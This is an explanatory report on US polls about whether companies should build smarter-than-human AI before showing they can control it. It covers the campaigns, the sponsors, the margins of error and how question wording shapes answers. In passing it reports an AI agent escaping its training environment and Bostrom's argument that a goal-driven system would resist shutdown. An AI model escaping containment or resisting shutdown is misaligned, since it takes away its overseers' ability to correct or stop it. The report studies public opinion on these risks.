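# Public views on building AI smarter than humans before knowing how to control it

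## What do "smarter than humans" and "control" mean in this debate?

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely US voters whether AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" before they "can demonstrate they can control them". In the full results, *AI Toplines* (2026), 82% agreed, 8% disagreed and 10% were not sure. Under this control-first condition, nobody should build such AI until its makers can show that people will stay in charge of it. Scientists, clergy, legislators and some heads of AI companies have backed versions of the condition, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

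The survey left "smarter than humans" undefined. The debate is about superhuman AI, or superintelligence, which is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A chess program that beats every human does not qualify, because it excels at only one task. Definitions vary slightly, even within one organisation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes superintelligence in one document as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In another, it describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a standard that a developer could meet well before the first.

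Expert-level AI, one step below superhuman AI, works on its own and matches skilled human experts across many tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults in which pollsters described both kinds before asking about them. Respondents were somewhat more resistant to the superhuman kind.

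In September 2026, President Trump signed an order that renames AI "Super Intelligence" across U.S. federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The official term covers AI in general, including existing chatbots. AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact at the White House at the same time, which TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) also reports. Despite its name, the pact is therefore not specifically about superhuman AI.

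Control is people's ability to direct, correct and shut down an AI system, whatever the system is inclined to do. Alignment is a match between the system's own aims and conduct and what people intend. Even an ordinary machine can have one without the other. A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps swallowing socks is not aligned, but its owner still has control because they can pick it up and switch it off. A car's airbag is aligned, since it does what the driver would want in a crash, but nobody can control it as it fires. It inflates faster than anyone can react and can't be reversed, which is fine as long as it fires at the right moment.

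Some people hope that aligning superhuman AI will make controlling it less necessary, but OpenAI's leaders doubt this. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they wrote that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Alignment still affects control, since a system whose goals match its makers' goals has less reason to resist them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, connects the two by saying that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

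Even the simplest piece of control, the off switch, could mean several things. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the June survey, separates three layers. Governments or suppliers can restrict the specialised chips that AI needs. A developer can cut off access to a running model or remove some of its abilities. Failing that, somebody can cut the power or the network connection at the data centre. The survey asked voters about a guaranteed off switch without specifying which kind.

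These questions matter in practice because companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that Meta meant to lead. Microsoft has since set up a superintelligence team, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, the company's leaders call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", though with limits as superintelligence comes closer. Yet developers' methods for directing their existing models are imperfect. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September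 2026 after an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its closed-off training environment. According to Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named losing control of alignment and too much power in too few hands that same month as the two things that could derail AI progress.

### How the demand reached the public

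The worry that people could lose control of intelligent machines is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, said in a 1951 talk that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, gave the argument the form it still has. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human ability would fall far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, after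 building it, whereas the control-first condition requires them to know how before they build it.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people would have to solve the control problem before the first superintelligence existed, since they might not get a second attempt. He reasoned that high intelligence can serve almost any goal, and that a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The book sold well and influenced several people who went on to run AI companies, but it produced no public campaign.

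The campaigns began in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, begins its history of such appeals with a Future of Life Institute letter from that March. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. In May the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the statement, which did not commit them to any specific action.

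In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* made a shorter and stricter demand. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. If scientists agreed that a superhuman system was controllable but the public still did not want one, the prohibition would stand. The statement that voters saw in June 2026 would not rule out building the system in that case. The June statement also does not specify who would judge whether a company has demonstrated control.

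OpenAI has also called for public consent. In its 2023 post *Governance of superintelligence*, the company said that people around the world should democratically decide the limits on AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to arrange this.

More than 71,000 people have signed the 2025 statement, 5,000 of them through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The AI Safety Newsletter called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, lists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists behind modern AI, alongside five Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. Other signatories include former chairman of the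 Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

Such different people can sign the same sentence partly because they interpret it differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it only required adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The actor Stephen Fry thought that superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". If Fry is right, no developer can ever meet the first condition, and the prohibition is permanent.

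### Five positions that polls run together

People who agree that companies should show they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it may favour any of several policies, which differ in their immediate effects on AI companies.

| Position | What happens to development | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | The law forbids superhuman AI | Nothing, short of repeal |
| Conditional ban | The law forbids it for now | A stated condition, such as proof of safety |
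| Pause | Work on the most advanced AI halts | A date, or a decision to resume |
| Mandatory standards | Work goes on under binding safety and security rules | No end needed, since nothing has stopped |
| Slower development | Work goes on at a lower speed | Safety work catching up |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar belong in the first row because in September 2026 they called for a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence (Slashdot, *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings*, 2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills in Britain and the US now seek a ban of some kind. The Statement on Superintelligence belongs in the second row. The control-first condition is also closest to that row, but the June wording covers only what companies "should not" do, and a voter could agree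 with it as a matter of corporate duty without wanting a law.

Amodei is the clearest example of the last row. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In November he repeated that stopping or pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable". According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" AI research done by AI, through international coordination. Their request was milder than Amodei's because having that capacity doesn't commit anyone to using it.

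Pollsters and campaigners often blur these distinctions. When the Future of Life Institute announced the 2025 statement, it said that 64% of Americans want superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The figure came from the institute's own survey, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits it into 34% who wanted development to wait for such assurance and 30% who thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The total is a fair count of people who object to building it now, but nearly half of them had rejected the conditional position that the institute attributed to them.

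In the same survey, 64% backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% of the sample backed both halting development and continuing it slowly. These people may have been confused, but more likely they dislike the present course, which only 5% of the sample supported, and would accept either alternative.

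The AI Policy Institute was more careful, but its labels also need checking against its questions. The policy it calls "an outright ban" would make it illegal "for the time being" to build anything more powerful than existing AI, until research proved the new systems safe. The institute itself points out that this ban is conditional, and it would apply long before anyone reached superhuman AI. The option for mandatory standards included a duty to prevent AI from "evading human control", so choosing standards over the ban was not a vote against control.

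### How a poll works

A poll estimates what millions of people think from the answers of about a thousand, and the estimate is only as good as the sample's resemblance to the population. The best way to get a representative sample is to choose people at random. For a May 2026 survey, Fox News had pollsters draw 1,002 registered voters at random from a national voter file and reach them by phone or text. The AI Policy Institute used a cheaper method, drawing on opt-in panels of people who have volunteered to take surveys.

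Either way, some groups answer more readily than others, so pollsters weight the results. If people without a degree make up 60% of voters but 40% of the sample, each of their answers counts as one and a half. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, weights its samples by age, gender, region, race, education and past vote. The AI Policy Institute used a similar list, without region, and gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, which are questions that catch people clicking without reading. Weighting can correct only for traits the pollster has measured, so the results will still be skewed if people who join online panels feel differently about technology from others of the same age, education and politics.

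The margin of error measures how far a poll's result is likely to be from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a random sample of *n* people, it is at most about 0.98/√*n* at the usual 95% level of confidence, which means that if pollsters repeated the survey many times, the range they reported would contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports 1,330 respondents, which gives a margin of 2.7 points. Weighting adds noise, which statisticians express as a design effect, here 1.68. Multiplying the 2.7 points by the square root of 1.68 gives the 3.5 points that the centre reports.

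The AI Policy Institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 points for its whole sample, which puts agreement with the June statement between roughly 78% and 86%. For the roughly 340 Republicans in the sample, the margin is closer to seven points, so small gaps between the parties mean little. The formula for these margins assumes a random sample, but the respondents were volunteers. The institute responds to this concern by saying that it had the polling firm YouGov repeat a set of its questions in 2023, with closely matching results. That is somewhat reassuring, but YouGov also relies on volunteers, so both polls could share the same bias.

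A poll's margin of error does not account for the effects of question wording. The June question asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a single statement. Such questions are open to acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with a statement whatever it says. A forced-choice question, which asks respondents to pick between two or more stated positions, avoids this problem, but its results depend on which alternatives the pollster chose. Neither format measures salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they think about politics or vote. Someone can quickly agree that AI companies should prove control first and never think about it again.

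## How many Americans want control to be shown first?

In US polls between September 2025 and September 2026, 58% to 82% of respondents opposed building superhuman AI, either altogether or until its makers show that they can control it. The range is wide mainly because pollsters asked different questions. Several of the sponsors also campaign on AI, so the wording of their polls deserves close attention.

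### Control as a condition

The highest figure, 82%, is for the control-first statement in the AI Policy Institute's poll of 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute placed it between two other statements about control and offered the same three answers each time: agree, disagree or not sure. Just before it, respondents read that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" as they grow more powerful, and that "Congress should ensure this risk is addressed". Of the 1,007 likely voters, 84% agreed, 7% disagreed and 10% were not sure. Just after it came the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems". Here 86% agreed, 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. (Rounding takes both totals to 101%.)

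The three majorities above 80% are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same people gave all three answers in a row and a tendency to agree with statements could have inflated all of them. The statement about Congress also combines two claims, so voters who wanted Congress to act but doubted that the risk was serious could not say so. In several other questions the institute included critics' arguments, such as that formal safety reviews could slow innovation, but it gave no arguments against the control statements. Before reading those statements, respondents had also answered six questions about testing, reviewing and setting standards for AI, two of which mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks and nuclear attacks.

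All of this probably raised agreement, but the effect would have to be very large to account for the majority. Even if a quarter of those who agreed with the control-first statement did so only out of habit, just over 60% of voters would still hold the view.

The Future of Life Institute's survey gave people more to read and more answers to choose from. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette ran it from 29 September to 5 October 2025, reaching 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that Meta and OpenAI intend to build it, and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Finally, they read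 that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

When asked whether and how companies should develop superhuman AI, 30% of respondents said never and 34% said to wait until people can control it and make it safe. The Future of Life Institute's 64% figure combines these two groups. Another 16% were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible. Bryson Gillette classed a further 16% as ambiguous, and the remaining 4% fell into none of these groups.

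When the firm asked the same question about expert-level AI, 17% said never and 40% wanted proof of safety and control first, so 57% opposed developing it under current conditions. Another 22% were ambiguous and 17% were in favour. Total opposition is only seven points higher for superhuman AI, but much more of it is unconditional. The share saying "never" is nearly double, while the share wanting proof first is 34% rather than 40%. Some people apparently would accept expert-level AI but oppose superhuman AI even with proof of safety and control.

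About a third of American adults chose the control-first condition when "never" was also an option. That figure is too narrow to compare with the June poll, because someone who thinks nobody should ever build superhuman AI also thinks nobody should build it before showing control, and so could agree with the AI Policy Institute's statement. The 64% is the right figure to compare with the 82%.

### Opposition without a condition

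Bryson Gillette surveyed voters on the subject again at the end of September 2026, polling 1,000 registered voters. It defined superintelligent AI as a system that outperforms people at almost everything, such as science, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it.

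These results are consistent, since voters who expect people to lose control have a reason to object. But the question about building superintelligent AI did not mention control or any other condition. A voter who would accept the technology after convincing proof that it could be controlled might have answered either way, depending on whether they imagined AI companies building it next year or after decades of safety research. The 58% therefore likely includes both voters who oppose ever building it and voters who only oppose building it now, in unknown proportions.

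An even larger share backed a proposal that included a permanent ban. Senator Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes it as a permanent ban on superintelligence alongside a pause on advanced AI. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, then asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% supported the combination and 25% opposed it.

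Respondents had to accept or reject the pause and the ban together, so a voter who wanted only the pause had to accept the ban too. The result therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of voters want to ban superhuman AI forever. In the Future of Life Institute's survey a year earlier, when people could choose between "never" and "not until it's safe", only 30% chose "never". Support for a permanent ban may have grown since, but it would have had to more than double to account for the difference.

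The bill's definition of superintelligence makes support for the ban even harder to interpret. According to Common Dreams, the ban covers programs "capable of surpassing human cognition and resisting human attempts to shut them down". A superhuman system that people could reliably switch off might not fit that description. Voters who understood the ban this way were supporting something fairly close to the control-first condition, even though the ban would never expire.

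### Human control as a task for government

AP-NORC ran the best-sampled of these polls, and it asked about control more generally. It interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September 2026, drawing them from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

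These respondents distinguished between goals, although questions about importance tend to produce high numbers because people can call everything important. About as many gave the same rating to protecting workers, but only about half gave it to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that just 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

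Still, a person can want the government to keep AI under human control without wanting to delay superhuman AI. An optimist might expect companies to work out how to control it as they build it, with officials watching. The AP-NORC result shows very wide support for human control of AI, but not how many people would delay development to ensure it.

"Human control" can also refer to a different issue, whether people make or supervise important decisions. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (February 2026) found that 79% of Americans wanted a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Three-quarters also thought that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*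 reports similar unease about civilian life. Although 68% of Americans use AI for personal purposes, many are uncomfortable with it making important decisions without supervision.

Both surveys concern who makes a particular decision. An army could satisfy the 79% by having an officer approve every strike, but that wouldn't show whether engineers could correct or shut down a superhuman system that worked against them. Such findings make the control-first majority more believable because they come from the same instinct, but they shouldn't be used to count how many Americans want control to be shown first.

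### Who paid for the polls

A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying anything, by choosing the subject, approving the wording and deciding which result goes in the headline. The Future of Life Institute published its survey on 19 October 2025, the same month it launched the Statement on Superintelligence. The survey's headline figure matched the statement's demand.

The AI Policy Institute wrote and ran its own questionnaire. It describes its work as "independent research and polling" and says it uses balanced framing and avoids questions designed to push an opinion. Advocates nevertheless use its results to campaign for AI legislation. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), which reports a January 2026 survey of contested congressional races, quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies for such legislation. Beall referred to "our polling" and said voters'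 answers were "why we need AI legislation now".

The institute seems to favor mandatory standards, since its June report stresses that voters prefer them to a ban. It therefore has less reason than the Future of Life Institute to exaggerate support for stopping development, though it still benefits when voters appear worried about control. Data for Progress usually polls for progressive causes, and both sponsors of the bill it tested are on the left. Bryson Gillette released its 2026 survey under its own name, but it is a public affairs firm and had worked for the Future of Life Institute a year earlier.

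*Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September web-panel poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that 76% put safety first in AI, 12% put innovation first, and 11% were not sure. The published results don't name a sponsor, so readers can't check for a sponsor's influence.

Polls by organisations with no campaign to promote also find broad public support for caution. AP-NORC (2026) lists the Associated Press and NORC as the funders of its poll, and its finding on human control is about as lopsided as the AI Policy Institute's. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Balara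 (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that nearly eight in ten voters in a May Fox News poll said federal action on AI regulation was extremely or very urgent.

More Americans want to slow AI development than stop it. Quinnipiac asked what US companies should do about the pace of AI development and offered four options. Only 30% of respondents chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% chose slowing down. The other 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll published twelve days earlier, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

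The Quinnipiac result is compatible with the 64% and the 82%. "Powerful AI systems" could include the next version of an ordinary chatbot, and a voter may be happy for companies to keep improving chatbots, more slowly, while still objecting to superhuman AI. But the result does show that not everyone who agrees with the control-first statement can be counted as a supporter of halting AI development now.

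Groups that favour faster innovation have also polled on AI. Morning Consult conducted its survey on lethal force for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally argues against heavy regulation of technology. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that promotes new technology, has also surveyed voters. Its *Americans want to feel in control of AI* found them almost evenly split on whether AI would be more helpful (42%) or more harmful (39%) in future. They leaned towards economic disruption as a bigger worry than AI falling out of human control. This suggests that loss of control is not most people's main concern about AI, though they could still want companies to prevent it.

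### How precise the figures are

The poll with the smallest margin of error is not always the most precise. A random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of about 3.1 points, which is 0.98 divided by the square root of 1,007. The AI Policy Institute reports 4.2 points because of the noise that weighting adds. Working backwards from the reported margin gives the effective sample size:

(0.98 / 0.042)² ≈ 545

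The 1,007 answers therefore give about as much precision as 545 answers from an equally weighted random sample. The institute's own results show part of this loss. The 823 respondents who had voted in 2024 were 82% of those interviewed but make up 95% of the sample after weighting, so the other 184 each count as about a quarter of a person on average.

The 4.2-point margin is also a maximum, which applies when a question divides people evenly. The margin is smaller when nearly everyone gives the same answer. For a share *p* and an effective sample of *n*, it is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 3.2 points for 82% and 545 people. Considering sampling error alone, agreement with the control-first statement was probably between 79% and 85%.

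The Future of Life Institute's survey has a stated margin of error of 2.2 points, exactly what the simple formula gives for 2,000 people. That formula ignores weighting, and Bryson Gillette weighted this sample too, so the real margin must be larger. If the weights were as uneven as the AI Policy Institute's, it would be about 3 points. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) also leaves out the effect of weighting, with a margin of 2.19 points for its 2,000 adults.

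AP-NORC surveyed more people than either but reports a larger margin of error, 2.9 points, because it accounts for the precision lost to weighting. Its effective sample is about 1,140. This loss varies even among web-panel polls of the same size. *AI Principles* (2026), a February poll of 1,004 likely voters, has a margin of 4.7 points and an effective sample of about 435, while the 4.0-point margin in *Trump and AI* implies an effective sample of 600.

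These corrections don't threaten the main result, since 64% is a clear majority whether the margin of error is 2.2 points or 3, but they help show which differences between polls are real. Margins of 4.2 and 3 points combine to a margin of about 5.2 points for the gap between two polls (the square root of 4.2² + 3²). The 18-point gap between the AI Policy Institute's 82% and the Future of Life Institute's 64% is far larger than that, so something other than sampling chance must explain it. The six-point gap between that 64% and Bryson Gillette's 58% a year later is only just larger than the margin and may mean very little.

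| Sponsor and pollster | Sponsor's interest | Dates and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, which ran its own poll | Its results support calls for AI legislation | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree, 10% not sure |
| Same poll | | | Congress should address the serious risk of losing control | 84% agree, 7% disagree, 10% not sure |
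| Same poll | | | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 86% agree, 6% disagree, 9% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute, with Bryson Gillette | Campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | Whether and how to develop superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once safe and controllable, 16% ambiguous, 16% in favour |
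| Same poll | | | Whether and how to develop expert-level AI | 17% never, 40% only once safe and controllable, 22% ambiguous, 17% in favour |
| Bryson Gillette | Public affairs firm that had worked for the Future of Life Institute | Late September 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| Same poll | | | How much control humans would keep | 61% little or none |
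| Data for Progress | Polls for progressive causes | September 2026; more than 1,300 likely voters | A pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| AP-NORC | No campaign on AI | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | No campaign on AI | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | What companies should do about the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

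## How much does the answer change with the wording of the question?

Majorities favor caution about advanced AI in nearly every wording pollsters try, but the share of people who would stop its development depends heavily on the other options offered. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute survey, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Later in the same survey, when asked to choose between mandatory standards and a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban.

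### One ban against two alternatives

The ban did much better when the alternative was no regulation at all, winning by 63% to 17%. The same people answered both questions, one right after the other, and the description of the ban was almost identical. Only the alternative changed much, so it must account for most of the 42-point difference. A habit of agreeing with statements can't explain the difference, because neither question asked people to agree with a statement. Nor can the survey's questions about safety, which came before both.

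Voters who switched were being consistent. A parent may prefer no trampoline to one without a safety net, but still like a trampoline with a net best. The AI Policy Institute reads support for the ban more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition. That seems right for at least 42% of voters, who chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards.

No question offered all three policies together. But 78% preferred standards to no regulation and 66% preferred standards to a ban, so at least 44% must have preferred standards to both.

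The institute found a similar but smaller effect when it asked about data centres. When the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, 57% of respondents supported keeping new ones out of their community. Support fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres with AI rules.

| Choice offered in June 2026 | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
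| The same ban, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Ban on new local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| The same ban, or data centres with AI rules | 38% | 47% | 15% |

The rules on offer covered safety, security, transparency and help for workers who lose their jobs. They would not make a data centre quieter or reduce its use of water and electricity, which may be why so many people still said no. The ban on more powerful AI has a smaller core of support, as about a fifth of voters still choose it when they could have rules instead.

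### Backing the condition but not the ban

Since 82% of voters agreed with the control-first condition and 66% chose standards over the ban, at least 48% did both. The two questions differ in several ways that could explain this.

The standards included a duty to keep AI from evading human control. A voter could reasonably take this to mean that a company would not be allowed to build AI it couldn't control. On that reading, the standards are a way to enforce the condition that control comes first, and 87% of voters chose either the standards or the ban.

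The standards option was also worded more attractively than the ban option. It would require companies to prevent two dangers, bioweapons and loss of control, which the ban option didn't mention. The institute says its forced choices mostly paired each option with its strongest objection, but the questions about standards, a ban and no regulation included no objections. Respondents weren't told that guardrails might fail, or that a US ban might let China take the lead.

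The ban also covers far more than superhuman AI, including a slightly better chatbot or a better tool for reading X-rays. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, opposition was seven points lower for expert-level AI than for superhuman AI. Lowering the threshold to "more powerful than today" would presumably reduce support further.

Finally, the statement is about what companies "should not" do, whereas the ban would make something illegal. People are often reluctant to forbid things even when they don't want to allow them. In an experiment the pollster Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy. When he asked a similar group whether the country should forbid such speeches, only 46% said yes, although the two answers have the same practical effect.

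The June survey can't show how much each of these differences contributed, because the control-first question and the ban question differ in all these ways. A pollster could find out by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings. Half might choose between standards and a ban on AI smarter than humans, and the other half between the same standards and a ban on AI more powerful than today's. Any large gap between the halves would come from the scope of the ban.

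### How much agree/disagree questions inflate agreement

*Question and Questionnaire Design* (Jon Krosnick and Stanley Presser, 2010) reviews many experiments of this kind on agree/disagree questions. In eight studies, some respondents were asked whether they agreed with a statement, while others chose between the same view and its opposite. Support for the view averaged 14 percentage points higher in the agree/disagree version. In ten other studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite.

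Taking 14 points off the 82% leaves 68%, which is still a large majority. The correction for this subject could be bigger, because acquiescence tends to be strongest among people who have no firm view, and many voters have probably never thought about who should be allowed to build superhuman AI. Many people will give an opinion on something they have never heard of. In the late 1970s, the political scientist George Bishop and colleagues asked Cincinnati residents about a fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act", and about a third offered a view.

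The simplest check is to give half the sample the opposite statement, for example that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans before they can show that they can control it. If the 82% figure is accurate, about 82% of that half should disagree. The June survey had no reversed statement, so its data can't show how many people held the view and how many agreed out of a habit of agreeing with statements.

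The poll allows a rough comparison between questions with and without opposing arguments. In eight questions, voters read one argument for and one against a single policy, such as export controls or protection for whistleblowers, then said whether they supported or opposed it. Support ranged from 55% to 71% and averaged 65%. The three statements about control came with no arguments against them, and agreement averaged 84%. Voters were also more often unsure after reading both sides (15% to 20%) than after reading the control statements (9% or 10%).

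That leaves a gap of about 19 points, which the format probably explains only in part. Most of the eight policies would give the government a specific new power or task, and some voters who want AI kept under control don't trust the government to do it. The least popular policy was working with other countries on shared safety standards, which some people oppose because they dislike international agreements on any subject.

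The order of questions can matter even more than their format. In 1948 American pollsters asked whether the US should let in reporters from Communist countries to send home the news as they saw it. About 37% said yes when this question came first, but 73% did when they had just been asked whether Russia should let in American reporters, presumably because most had said yes to that and wanted to be fair.

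In the June 2026 survey, the earlier safety questions and the warning about losing control may have raised agreement with the control-first statement, but measuring that effect would require a second group who saw the questions in a different order. Question order is still a poor explanation for the gap between 82% and 21%. The choice between standards and a ban came after all the same warnings, so if those warnings had made people more cautious in general, they should have raised support for the ban too. Only the sentence immediately before the control-first statement is likely to have raised agreement with it without also raising support for the ban.

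### Federal oversight in eight wordings

Questions about government oversight gave steadier results. The AI Policy Institute asked about it in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was highest for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. It was lowest for government testing of the most advanced models for national-security risks, in a question that included critics' argument that testing might slow American AI and give officials too much influence over private firms.

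The other six results fall between these. For example, 65% of voters wanted companies to submit their most advanced models for review, and 22% wanted review to be voluntary. Asked who should lead on safety standards, 62% chose the government and 24% chose the companies. Comparing the review to the one for new drugs seems to have made little difference, since 68% supported a formal review with the comparison and 65% supported one without it.

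Support for oversight doesn't depend on a single phrase. But the eight questions differed in policy as well as wording, so the 19-point range can't be attributed to wording alone. The institute says it tested some topics with split samples, in which random groups of respondents see different versions of a question. Its published results, however, show smaller groups only for two background questions about voting and party, so the range, as published, compares the same people's answers to all eight policy questions.

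### When the question offers a middle course or names a cost

People tend to choose a middle course when a question offers one. In the September 2026 CBS News poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most of them worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

Questions about pace don't mention a remedy. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said about the right pace, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll seven months later, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said about right and 8% said too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

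Those three AP-NORC figures add up to 99%, so almost everyone chose one of the three answers. The two polls used different samples, and opinion may have shifted between them, but the comparison suggests that when people can't easily say "not sure", the undecided mostly choose "about right" or "too slow". If so, few of the majority who say AI is moving too fast are merely guessing. That majority was larger still in an Economist/YouGov poll, at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

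A person can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or electricity bills and have no view on whether anyone can control a superhuman system. Survey results about the pace of AI therefore give only general support to the finding that most people want to know how to control such a system before it is built.

In 2025 Gallup asked a question that stated the downside of each option. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have held both views.

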